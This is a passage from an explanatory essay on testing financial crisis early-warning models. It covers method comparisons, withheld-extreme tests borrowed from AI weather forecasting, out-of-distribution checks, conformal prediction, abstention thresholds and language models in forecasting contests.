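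The indicators also differ. The four most important in Bluwstein and colleagues' models are credit growth and the slope of the yield curve (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates), each measured at home and abroad. Beutel and colleagues use neither the slope nor global credit. In Bluwstein and colleagues' models, global credit growth has almost no effect on the predicted risk until it is high, when the risk rises steeply. A tree-based model can learn this pattern from the data, but a logit model can represent it only if someone adds a term for it.

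The flexible methods' advantage probably depends most on the long history. To test separate figures for household and business loans, Bluwstein and colleagues had to cut the data to 901 rows, mostly from after the Second World War. On those rows, with the original indicators, logit, the random forest and the extremely randomised trees all had an AUC of 0.83. The flexible methods may have lost their advantage because they need more crises to learn from, or because the relationships before the war were less linear. In either case, an authority with only postwar data has little reason to expect the gain from 31% to 18%.

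Holopainen and Sarlin's study is harder to reconcile with Beutel and colleagues' because the two look so similar. It covers 15 European countries and 15 crises, predicts 5 to 12 quarters ahead and starts its recursive test in mid-2005. Yet nearest neighbours scored 0.78 and logit only 0.48. These scores are not on quite the same scale as Beutel and colleagues' because the two studies weight missed crises differently. Holopainen and Sarlin's main version included quarters whose outcomes nobody could have known yet. When they removed those quarters, average usefulness fell from 0.46 to 0.32, but the ranking of methods hardly changed and the traditional methods lost slightly more than the others. They also had to drop one indicator, so removing the quarters does not explain the whole fall.

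The leak therefore raised the models' scores but does not explain their ranking. Beutel and colleagues suggest another cause. By their count, more than 95% of the pre-crisis quarters in Holopainen and Sarlin's data fall in the test period, so the first models had almost no crises to learn from, and the ranking could depend on which crises those were. This is plausible but unproven, because nobody in the work described here has run both sets of models on both datasets.

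One response is to combine methods. Holopainen and Sarlin found that averages of several models did significantly better than single ones in both of their tests. Fouliard and colleagues go further and let the weights change over time, in data for seven countries from 1985 to 2019. In the simplest version of their approach, each model's weight is proportional to

e^(−η*L*)

where *L* is the model's total past error and η sets how fast the weights respond. With η = 1, a model with a total error of 2 gets about seven times the weight of one with a total error of 4. The method has to wait up to twelve quarters to learn whether a forecast was right, so the weights always lag behind events.

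Fouliard and colleagues combine 26 models and report forecasts with a high ratio of correct to false signals in most cases. The most informative models changed over time, which fits the other studies, where no model was consistently best. In the long run, the method's error per quarter is mathematically guaranteed to approach that of the best fixed combination of the models. However, with *N* models, *T* quarters and the best choice of η, the guarantee only limits the total excess error over that combination to √(2*T* ln *N*). For 26 models and all 139 quarters in the data, that allows an excess squared error of about 0.22 per quarter. Forecasting a 50% risk every quarter would give a squared error of 0.25, so the guarantee rules out very little, and the case for the method rests on its actual forecasts.

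### Withholding the worst storms

An authority may worry most about a crisis worse than any on record. A stronger test for this removes the most severe events from the training data and has the model forecast them. There are too few financial crises to do this well, but weather researchers have long records of storms.

In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on global data from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data, and another on data without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on a five-point scale. They then tested the versions on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast these storms accurately, so it had not learned to extrapolate from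 weaker ones. It was still about as accurate as the full version for global weather as a whole, so a reviewer who looked only at average scores would have missed the fault.

The researchers trained further versions without the strong cyclones of one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions had some skill in forecasting category 5 storms in that basin, apparently because they had learned about strong storms from the other oceans. In a later paper, some of the same researchers call this "translocation", as opposed to extrapolation. They examine the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024, which brought about twice the highest rainfall in the training data for that region. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, forecast the storm eight days ahead. The researchers attribute this to similar storms elsewhere in its training data, and found no evidence that it had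 extrapolated from weaker ones.

Pooling records of financial crises from different countries relies on the same kind of transfer, but it should work less well. The physics of a cyclone is the same in every ocean, while deposit insurance, bankruptcy law and the structure of banks vary between countries. Pooling also can't help with a kind of crisis that no country has had before.

Record-breaking weather offers a similar test without retraining, since a record is more extreme than anything earlier at that place. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang and colleagues compared several AI models with the European weather centre's physics-based model. For record heat, cold and wind, the AI models had larger errors at nearly all forecast lengths. They tended to underestimate these extremes, and by more when the old record was broken by a wider margin.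 The physics-based model relies on equations that still apply in unprecedented conditions, though its approximations can fail there.

AI models now forecast most cyclones very well. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024) found that AI forecasts of storms' paths were good enough to use directly, but that forecasts of their strength needed correction. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models, which give a range of possible outcomes, on 178 cyclones. It found that the operational ones improved cyclone forecasts in several respects, and that their gains over the European centre's physics-based forecasts were larger near cyclones than for the world as a whole.

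A model with these successes could still fail on unprecedented storms. Suppose 176 of 178 storms resemble earlier ones, and a new model cuts the error on them by 20% but doubles it on the other two. The average error still falls by 19%. Neither a good average over mostly familiar storms nor the removal experiment, which used an older model, shows how today's models would do on a storm stronger than any in their training data.

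A financial authority can use the same design for outcomes with more cases, such as losses at individual banks. The developers would remove the worst tenth of losses from the training data, retrain the model and measure how far it underestimates the losses they removed. They should also train a comparison version with the same number of losses removed at random. Otherwise they can't tell whether the model failed because it had no severe cases or because it had fewer cases.

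### Crises that never happened

Even the strictest test on the withheld 2008 crisis shows only whether earlier crises contained enough information to predict it. Fouliard and colleagues accept that their method cannot predict a type of crisis that has never occurred, such as one caused by a cyberattack, unless it shares features with earlier ones. Testing a model on a new type of crisis requires invented cases.

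The mildest invented cases are real ones with small changes. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) adds random disturbances to the starting conditions of one hurricane to test how imperfect inputs affect an AI model's forecasts. For an early warning model, the reviewer could change each indicator by as much as statistical agencies usually revise it. If the warning appears under some of these changes but not others, the authority shouldn't base an expensive measure on it until the figures are final.

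A written scenario can test a specific weakness. One worry is that lending moves to firms outside the official statistics. The weights that Beutel and colleagues publish for their logit model make this easy to check. If credit is two standard deviations above its usual gap from trend and everything else is average, the estimated risk is

1 / (1 + e^(2.771 − 0.531 × 2)) ≈ 15%

That is above the model's threshold of 10.9%, so the model gives a warning. If half of the excess lending comes from firms that the statistics leave out, the recorded gap is only one standard deviation. The estimate then falls to 9.6% and the model gives no warning, although the boom is just as large. The authority can respond by collecting data on those lenders before a crisis.

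Nobody knows the correct probability for most scenarios, but reviewers can ask several experts to write down which of two invented cases is more dangerous before they see the model's answers. Each dangerous case should be paired with a harmless one that differs in one respect, such as a similar credit boom at banks with twice as much capital. Without the harmless cases, a model that always warns of a crisis would pass. Experts' scenarios can be too mild. For example, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac tested the two companies against a scenario in which house prices rose for ten quarters before they fell.

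Simulations can produce cases that no expert would think of. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start with a real hurricane and a weather model that lets them calculate how any small change in the starting conditions alters the later storm. They choose an outcome and repeatedly adjust the starting conditions to bring the storm closer to it. They turned Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, into a storm that turned west and struck the American coast, as Sandy did in 2012. The simulated storm was more intense than Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. The changes to the starting conditions were small, and the method also worked for four other hurricanes.

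This shows that such a storm is possible according to the weather model, but not how likely it is. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines a climate model, an AI emulator that approximates it with less computation, and an algorithm for sampling rare events. A common form of such sampling runs many simulations, keeps those heading towards an extreme, and restarts several slightly altered copies of each. If one run in ten passes at each of three stages, the event has a probability of 1 in 1,000. With 100 runs per stage, 300 partial runs yield about ten examples, which would otherwise take about 10,000 full runs.

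A financial simulation needs assumptions about how people react, and these are much less certain than the equations for air and water. In the earlier example of funds forced to sell bonds, the price fell by about 6.4%. The fall would be about 3.3% if the sales had half the assumed effect on the price, and about 17% if they had twice the effect, in which case the funds would lose about nine tenths of their capital. Records from calm markets are little help in estimating which value would apply in a panic.

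The reviewer should therefore run the simulation with a range of such values and report the model's results for each. If a warning model ranks fragile systems above sturdy ones only at the value its developers chose, it has learned their assumption. Separate teams should also build the simulation and the warning model. If one team builds both and overlooks a way for losses to spread, both will omit it and the test will not reveal the error.

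## Flagging cases the model should not answer

The tests described so far measure a model's results over many cases, but an official usually asks about one. A model with a good overall record can still be given a bank or a boom unlike any in its training data. It may answer confidently anyway, because a model's confidence can increase as cases get further from that data. The authority therefore needs a separate check on each query. If the case is too unfamiliar or the answer too uncertain, the model should abstain, meaning that it gives no answer and the case goes to a person or another procedure.

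### Measuring distance from the training data

Consider a crisis model with two inputs, annual credit growth and the slope of the yield curve (long-term minus short-term interest rates). Its training data contain two rows from each of four periods.

| Period | Credit growth | Slope in the two rows, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2 and 3 |
| B | 6% | 1 and 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 and 1 |
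| D | 14% | −1 and 0 |

In these records, faster credit growth has always come with a flatter curve. An official asks about a country with credit growth of 12% and a slope of 2.5.

The simplest check compares each input with its range in the training data. Credit growth ran from 2% to 14% and the slope of the yield curve from −1 to 3, so both values pass. But no past credit boom came with such a steep yield curve, and checking one input at a time can't detect this.

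Mahalanobis distance allows for the way inputs move together:

D² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

Here *x* is the new case, μ holds the average of each input, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. The new case has a distance of 5.1, while no training case has a distance above 1.7. A country with the same credit growth and a slope of −0.5 would be just as far from the average on each input, but its distance would be only 1.3 because it fits the usual pattern.

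Mahalanobis distance treats the data as a single cloud. If past cases formed two groups, such as calm years and panics, a case halfway between them could look typical even if nothing like it had ever happened. Measuring the distance to the nearest past case avoids this problem. With each input divided by its standard deviation, the new case is 1.30 from its nearest neighbour. Every training case has a neighbour 0.82 away, but that neighbour is the other row from the same period. When rows from the same period are excluded, no training case is more than 1.21 from its nearest neighbour, so the new case is slightly more isolated than any past one.

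The convex hull, the region that the training cases enclose, gives a yes-or-no answer. At credit growth of 12%, the hull covers slopes from −0.5 to 0.5, so the new case is well outside. Constructing the hull takes far too long when there are many inputs. King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), avoid this by asking only whether some weighted average of the past cases equals the new one:

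Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ = *x*, with Σ *w*ᵢ = 1 and every *w*ᵢ ≥ 0

Standard software for linear programming can answer this in seconds.

King and Zeng also prove that models can disagree more as cases get further from the data. If two models agree at a point in the middle of the data, and their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂, their predictions at a distance *d* from that point differ by at most (L₁ + L₂)*d*. For example, if one model's predicted risk changes by at most 3 percentage points for each point of credit growth, and the other's by at most 1, their predictions can differ by up to 4 percentage points when credit growth is 1 point away and up to 40 when it is 10 points away. The models may still agree far from the data, but the data can't be used to guarantee that they will.

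A case inside the hull can lie in a gap between past cases, so King and Zeng also recommend counting the past cases nearby. They advise removing outliers first, since a single extreme case can stretch the hull. The test is most useful for models with few inputs, because with dozens of inputs almost every new case falls outside the hull.

### What the hull test showed about a study of peacekeeping

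In 2000, Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis published a study of what helps build peace after civil wars. One of their models, based on data from 122 wars, estimated that a multidimensional United Nations operation, which combines peacekeeping with civilian work such as overseeing elections, multiplied the odds of success by 23. Only seven of the wars had such an operation.

To estimate the UN's effect, the model has to predict what would have happened in each war if the UN had done the opposite. King and Zeng checked each of these 122 hypothetical cases and found them all outside the convex hull of the real cases. On average, a hypothetical case was close to only 1.3% of the real ones.

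They then added one term to the model that let the UN's effect depend on how long the war had lasted. The two models gave almost the same predictions for all but six of the real wars, but their predictions for the hypothetical cases had very little relationship to each other. In the new model, a UN operation multiplied the odds of success by only about 1.3 after the shortest wars, and by more after longer ones.

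Doyle and Sambanis replied that their original model fitted the data better. King and Zeng answered in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference* (2007) that most of the available measures of fit did not support this. The hull test shows that the size of the estimated effect depended heavily on a modelling choice the data could not settle, not that peacekeeping failed.

A flagged answer can still be right if there are good reasons to trust the form of the model, such as the accounting link between a bank's losses and its insolvency. King and Zeng (2009) accept in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* that their tests may be too cautious when stronger assumptions hold, though observational data can't test those assumptions.

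King and Zeng's 2007 reply also lists what researchers can do when a question is too far from the data. They can report the extra uncertainty, collect closer cases, use theory to choose between models, test other predictions of the theory, or ask a different question. In the crisis example, the official could ask about credit growth of 12% with a slope of 0.5, which is at the edge of the hull, and then judge separately what difference the steeper curve makes.

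### Weighting inputs by their importance

The distances above give a surprising value the same weight whether the input is important or irrelevant. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose a remedy for environmental maps, where researchers often apply a model to regions without training data. They multiply each standardised input by its importance to the model, measured by how much the error grows when they shuffle that input's values. They then calculate a dissimilarity index by dividing the distance from a new case to the nearest training case by the average distance between training cases.

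They calculate the index for every training case, using only neighbours from other cross-validation groups, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these values. New cases with an index at or below the threshold are in the model's area of applicability, where its cross-validation error should hold on average.

In the crisis example, if both inputs are equally important and each period forms its own group, the threshold corresponds to a distance of 1.21. The new case is 1.30 away, so it is just outside. If the yield curve is only a tenth as important as credit growth, the new case's distance falls to 0.46 and the threshold to 0.90, which puts the case inside. This makes sense if the yield curve doesn't matter. But the two inputs moved together so closely in the training data that a model could have relied on credit growth alone even if the curve does matter. The case would then pass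 because of a fault in the model.

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method in 972 simulations with 25 to 100 training points each. Inside the area of applicability, the prediction error was on average within 0.002 of the cross-validation error, while outside it was considerably larger. The simulated outcome followed the same formula everywhere on the map, so these tests do not show how well the method works in places where the relationship between predictors and outcome differs. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) adds a count of the training cases within the threshold distance, which shows when a case falls inside the area only because it resembles a single unusual training case.

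For images, developers usually measure distances between the features that a network computes, rather than between pixels. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that a form of Mahalanobis distance on such features was best at detecting unfamiliar images. But Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that an input's distance in a network's features and the network's uncertainty about it are both different from unfamiliarity. A network trained to separate failing banks from sound ones may ignore whatever is new about a new kind of bank. Li and colleagues find that larger models and more data don't remove this problem.

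### Disagreement between models

Developers can also train a model several times, with different random seeds or resampled data, and compare the answers to one query. If ten models all give a bank a 50% chance of failing, they agree that it could go either way. If five say 5% and five say 95%, the average is still 50%, but the training data don't determine the answer. For estimates *p*ₘ with average *p̄*,

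*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*ₘ(1 − *p*ₘ) + variance of *p*ₘ

The left side is the total uncertainty, which is 0.25 for both sets of models. When all ten models predict 50%, the variance is zero, so all the uncertainty is due to chance. When they split, about 0.05 is due to chance and 0.20 to disagreement. Disagreement is the better reason to refer a case, because more information might resolve it.

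Agreement among the models in an ensemble can mislead, especially when they are tree-based. Meyer and Pebesma show that intervals based on the trees in a random forest stay equally wide however far a case lies beyond the training data. Agreement among separately trained neural networks is more informative. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, these networks often give better probabilities under moderate distribution shift but can still be confidently wrong under severe shift.

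### Conformal prediction with 22 crises

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put an interval around its next prediction, with a guaranteed chance of containing the outcome. It works with any model. Suppose that a model predicts how much output a country will lose in a banking crisis, as a percentage of GDP, and that its developers have withheld 22 crises from training to calibrate the intervals. In the simplest version, they

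1. predict the loss in each of the 22 crises and record the size of the error;
2. sort the errors from smallest to largest;
3. take the *k*th smallest, where *k* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1) rounded up, *n* is the number of calibration cases and 1 − α is the coverage they want, meaning the chance that the interval contains the outcome;
4. add this error to the new prediction, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

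The table shows the result if the model predicts a loss of 12% and its two largest past errors were 7 and 9 percentage points.

| Coverage wanted | (1 − α)(*n* + 1) | Error used | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20.7 | 21st of 22 | 5% to 19% |
| 95% | 21.85 | 22nd of 22 | 3% to 21% |
| 99% | 22.77 | 23rd, which does not exist | Unbounded |

If the new crisis is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 23 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is not the largest is 22 in 23, or about 96%, which is the highest coverage that a finite interval built this way can guarantee. The 95% interval therefore depends entirely on the largest calibration error, and a 99% interval needs at least 99 calibration cases.

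Using all 22 crises for calibration would also leave none for training. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes versions that refit the model many times instead of splitting the data, but even these can't produce a bounded 99% interval from 22 cases.

When the outcome is yes or no, the method returns a set of answers, and a set containing both "crisis" and "no crisis" amounts to abstaining. Overall coverage can mislead just as overall accuracy can, because always answering "no crisis" scores well on both. A reviewer should ask for the coverage among crises alone, although that again depends on only 22 cases.

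### Why a crisis breaks the guarantee

The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains this as a sequence being equally likely to appear in any order, so that (*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ) has the same joint distribution after any reordering. Financial data fail this condition, since the autumn of 2008 would stand out even if the months from 2005 to 2009 were shuffled. If the calibration errors come from calm periods, the intervals will be too narrow in a panic. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the guarantee holds for any data distribution, but not when the distribution shifts.

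*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) measures such a shift in a case study of Covid-19. It compares the distributions of the scores that conformal prediction uses in place of errors, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was between 0.68 and 0.96 on the tasks with catastrophic failures.

Barber and colleagues' repair gives more weight to past cases that probably resemble the new one, usually the most recent. They prove that the loss of coverage is at most

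Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ / (1 + Σ *w*ᵢ)

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of case *i*, fixed in advance, and *d*ᵢ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the joint distribution changes if that case and the new one trade places. On Australian electricity data, intervals with a target of 90% covered 85.2% of outcomes without weights and 89.0% with them, and were about 7% wider. Giving recent data more weight in the model as well raised coverage to 89.3% and made the intervals narrower than the original ones.

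Discounting older cases works much less well when records are short and the break is sudden. Suppose each quarter counts 4% less than the one after it. If conditions changed *k* quarters ago, the loss of coverage is at most 0.96^*k*. This bound takes 74 quarters, more than 18 years, to fall below five percentage points. Coverage may recover sooner, but that isn't guaranteed. Discounting by 10% a quarter would shorten the wait, but the whole past would then carry the weight of only nine cases. A 95% interval needs 19, so it would be unbounded. Barber and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a case from a completely new distribution.

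Some methods widen the intervals after each miss and narrow them after each success. This brings coverage to its target in the long run for any sequence of data. However, a 95% target allows ten misses in 200 quarters, and all ten could come in the same crisis.

*Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (Oancea, 2026) combines such adjustments with weights based on how recent and how similar past conditions are. On the worst of 48 economic and financial series, its intervals covered 80.7% of outcomes, compared with 75.0% for a method with narrower intervals. The weights accounted for only a small part of the improvement. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) can maintain coverage when both inputs and outcomes shift, but only for kinds of shift that the developers specify beforehand.

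### Choosing when to abstain

Any of these measures can determine which cases the model answers once someone sets a threshold. A stricter threshold means fewer errors among the model's answers but more referrals to staff. Suppose a supervisor tests a model on 1,000 past filings, where each wrong answer creates 20 hours of work and each referral creates two.

| Share of cases answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Total cost in hours |
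|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 8.0% | 1,600 |
| 90% | 45 | 5.0% | 1,100 |
| 80% | 28 | 3.5% | 960 |
| 60% | 15 | 2.5% | 1,100 |

The cheapest of these options is for the model to answer 80% of cases. Referring a case is worthwhile if the model's chance of getting it wrong is greater than the cost of a referral divided by the cost of an error, which is 10% here. Chow worked out the best trade-off between errors and referrals in 1970. The calculation assumes that staff get every referred case right. If the authority knows their actual error rate, it should use that instead.

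Researchers also call the share of cases a model answers "coverage", which is different from the coverage of an interval. A supervisor can estimate the trade-off between this share and the error rate well from thousands of filings, but not from 22 crises. The reviewer should also count the real events among the referred cases, because a model could achieve a very low error rate by answering only in obviously quiet years.

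### Whether these signals predict errors

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of uncertainty estimates under distribution shift. Later researchers cite it as evidence that many such estimates get worse as the shift grows, and newer tests have had the same result.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) examines how much accuracy models gain by abstaining. As the inputs shifted further from the training data, accuracy fell further below what a perfect choice of cases would achieve, so the models were no longer abstaining on the hard cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that analyse satellite images. The benefit of abstaining on the least confident 10% of cases fell to zero as the shift grew. For the most overconfident models, abstaining lowered accuracy, because they were right more often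 on the cases they declined than on those they answered.

An easier task is to estimate a model's accuracy on a whole new dataset before the outcomes are known. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten methods for doing this, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets that differ from the training data. The methods worked for some differences, such as artificial image corruptions, but not for all the complex ones found in practice. Success on artificially blurred images is therefore poor evidence that a method will work on a new kind of bank.

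Unfamiliar inputs don't always cause serious errors, either. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine pretrained models on three real datasets, including one on home-equity credit. All nine performed worse when the data shifted, by 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the type of shift. If an authority refused every case from a shifted group, it would sometimes discard answers that were nearly as good as usual. It should check in its own records whether the model makes errors more often on flagged cases than on the rest.

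### Problems that no check on the inputs can find

Every check described here can fail if the relation between warning signs and outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs does not. Distances, disagreement and confidence are all calculated from the inputs and a fixed model, so their distributions also stay the same. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves that no combination of such scores can then detect the change better than chance.

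Sanderink confirmed this with images. Combined scores detected corrupted images very well, with an AUC of 0.955, but when the images stayed the same and only their labels changed, the AUC was exactly 0.5. For a model that ranked up to 100 American shares, the scores identified bad days with an AUC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

Looking for similar past cases can make matters worse. *TabDivER* (2026) examines industrial datasets in which the test cases come later than the training cases. In these datasets, the most similar past cases were often out of date because the same features had come to mean something different. An official who sees five near-identical past cases beside a prediction may trust the prediction more than they should.

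Comparing predictions with outcomes works better. In Sanderink's simulations, a monitor based on the model's recent results identified bad days with an AUC of 0.72, but using it to stop trading was expensive because it did so 47% of the time. The full set of controls reduced the largest loss in crises only from 7.4% to 6.7%, while the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 2.73 to 1.88. A crisis model would also be harder to monitor this way, because its mistakes can take years to appear, whereas a trading model's mistakes show up in share prices within weeks.

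These checks can't detect a wrong objective either. The health model that predicted costs instead of medical need could have passed all of them, since its patients resembled those in its training data and its cost predictions looked sound. Narrow intervals around the predicted costs would have made it look more trustworthy.

### When a crisis makes every case unfamiliar

In a crisis, the checks may work as intended and flag every case at once. Suppose a supervisor's model of 120 banks uses interest rates and national credit growth as well as each bank's accounts. If interest rates move outside their past range, the checks will flag all 120 banks on the same day. Ten analysts who each need two working days per bank would take 24 working days to review them all, but depositors can empty a bank in one or two days.

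This problem is easy to miss in the average abstention rate. A model that abstains on 1% of cases in 96 calm quarters and on every case in four crisis quarters has an average rate of about 5%, which sounds manageable. The reviewer should set the thresholds using data up to 2006, apply them to each quarter from 2007 to 2009, and report the share of flagged cases for each quarter.

If most flags come from inputs that all banks share, the model's ranking of banks may still be useful even if its probabilities are not. In a logit model without interaction terms, a shared input adds the same amount to every bank's score, so an extreme interest rate changes all the probabilities but not the ranking. The supervisor could then use the ranking to decide which banks to examine first, provided that the bank-level warning signs still mean what they did before. This doesn't work if the effect of a bank's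 own figures depends on interest rates, as it can in tree-based models and neural networks.

Loosening the threshold during the crisis would reduce referrals only by letting the model answer the cases the check was meant to stop. If the test on 2007 to 2009 shows that the model would have abstained almost throughout, the authority needs another procedure ready for that situation and shouldn't count the model among its crisis tools.

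## Whether general-purpose language models escape the shortage of data

A supervisor whose crisis model gives no prediction for any case might turn to a general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT or Claude. The crisis model has learned from a table of perhaps 22 crises, while the language model has learned from an enormous body of text that includes histories of bank panics, bankruptcy laws, official inquiries and central bankers' memoirs.

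### What wide reading adds to a table of crises

An event missing from one authority's records may be familiar from another field. For example, a country may never have had a bank fail because of a cyberattack, but a language model has still been trained on text about attacks on hospitals, depositors who lost access to their money for other reasons, and the law on suspending payments. It can combine these to reason about the case without records of past outcomes.

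In his December 2025 slides, Danielsson compares a Bank of Canada estimate that American tariffs of 25% would cut GDP by 6% with one from DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. DeepSeek built its own economic model in 12 seconds and estimated a 4% cut, with a range of 1% to 8%. This was a usable analysis of a shock with few modern precedents, although the fact that DeepSeek's range includes the Bank's estimate doesn't show that either figure was right.

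This is hard to reconcile with the view of 2023 and 2024 that AI only matches patterns. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) answered an early form of that objection by comparing a student of game theory who memorises the solutions to particular games, and fails when the payoffs change, with one who can solve new games. The paper argued that language models often resemble the second student, and later evidence supports this. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he withdrew that judgement, partly because the models had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics.

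Unlike a mathematical problem, though, a bank run doesn't come with all the information needed to solve it. If nobody has recorded which firms owe money to a failing bank, better reasoning won't help a supervisor identify them.

### Forecasting contests contain few disasters

The best current evidence comes from contests on the forecasting site Metaculus. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot Metaculus built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in the Summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026.

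A separate series compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the average was −1.25. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts it at −0.26 for the summer, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

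Few of the questions seem to have been about rare, severe events, though *FutureEval Spring Results* groups the spring questions only by topic and format and does not count those about such events. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. The questions resolved within months, and a third of the yes-or-no questions resolved "yes", so the average event was far more common than a banking crisis.

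Even a contest with some questions about disasters could reward a forecaster who underestimates the risk. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 2% while another says 0.1%. The second forecaster beats the first by 1.9 points if the disaster doesn't happen and loses by 300 if it does. With five such questions about independent events, there is a 90% chance that none of the disasters happens and the second forecaster comes out ahead.

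Another contest, ForecastBench, compares AI with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute announced the result in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes what the result means. Its *Not So Fast* describes an episode in which superforecasters barely changed their forecast after prominent news about the Federal Reserve and were right, and argues that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves.

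Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, but an independent calculation supports part of its argument. On some questions, ForecastBench shows participants the current price in a prediction market. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of 527 forecasters had demonstrably beaten that price after adjusting for the number of forecasters tested. Copying the price is a sensible way to score well. But an authority wants to hear about a crisis before markets expect one, and a forecaster who followed the markets in 2006 would have given little warning of the financial crisis.

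### When rapid growth may stop

Contest scores can also hide errors in the size of a predicted change. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested about 30 language models on series that grow ever faster and may then break, such as epidemics and housing bubbles. For each series, the models gave five points of a probability distribution, including a 90th percentile, the value the outcome should stay below nine times in ten.

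In several of the tests, the more capable models did better over short horizons and worse over long ones. For forecasts of house prices in 19 American cities, made 36 months ahead from data up to December 2005, the rank correlation between a model's general ability and its accuracy was −0.67. It was −0.62 for simulated epidemics, but +0.61 for series that grew in a straight line before a similar fall. The problem therefore comes from fast growth combined with a break in the trend.

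A yes-or-no score can miss this. Suppose house prices stand at 100 and two models both give a 70% chance that they will be higher in three years. One model puts its 90th percentile at 130 and the other at 180. If prices then fall to 90, both models get the same score on whether prices rose. But the usual penalty for a 90th percentile that turns out too high is a tenth of the gap between it and the actual price, which is 4 for the first model and 9 for the second. In a simulated strategy game, Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions (+0.45) but worse on long-range questions about amounts (−0.42).

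The error was in the upper end of the forecasts. The lower end changed little with model ability, so the study does not show that better models are worse at foreseeing a fall in house prices. The subtitle's phrase for the worse forecasts, "when it matters most", therefore overstates the result for bank supervision. For measles, where high numbers are the danger, the stronger models' high estimates were closer to the truth in the worst seasons but scored worse in the many ordinary ones.

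Merrill and colleagues chose the housing, hyperinflation and Covid-19 series because they already knew that growth had broken. Measles is a fairer test because they used every suitable series from 1928 to 1962. The correlation there was weaker, at −0.41 for forecasts 20 weeks ahead. The strongest model they tested was Claude Opus 4.6, and developers have since released stronger ones. Limited reasoning probably doesn't explain the result. Most of the tests kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, but the reversal in the strategy game was larger among models that reasoned at their normal level.

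The models did not always allow for dangers they could identify. When asked directly, they correctly identified the hyperinflation crises in 46 of 48 tests. But when Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from the 1980s, it mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise them and still continued the trend, giving a middle estimate about seven million times the actual value.

### Stated confidence and changes of wording

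A model's calibration error is the average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), a general model had a calibration error of 17.4 percentage points before training on forecasts and 5.25 points afterwards. Even the smaller error would be more than twice the size of an annual crisis risk of 2.3%.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports errors of only 1.6 to 4.1 points for language models that estimated cybersecurity risks. The models predicted how often one AI agent would succeed at hacking tasks, given the other agents' results. Two of the three benchmarks had 20 and 23 agents, about as many as the banking crises in Beutel and colleagues' data. Small samples therefore need not prevent good estimates, but the agents all faced the same set of tasks, whereas each banking crisis happened under different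 laws and conditions.

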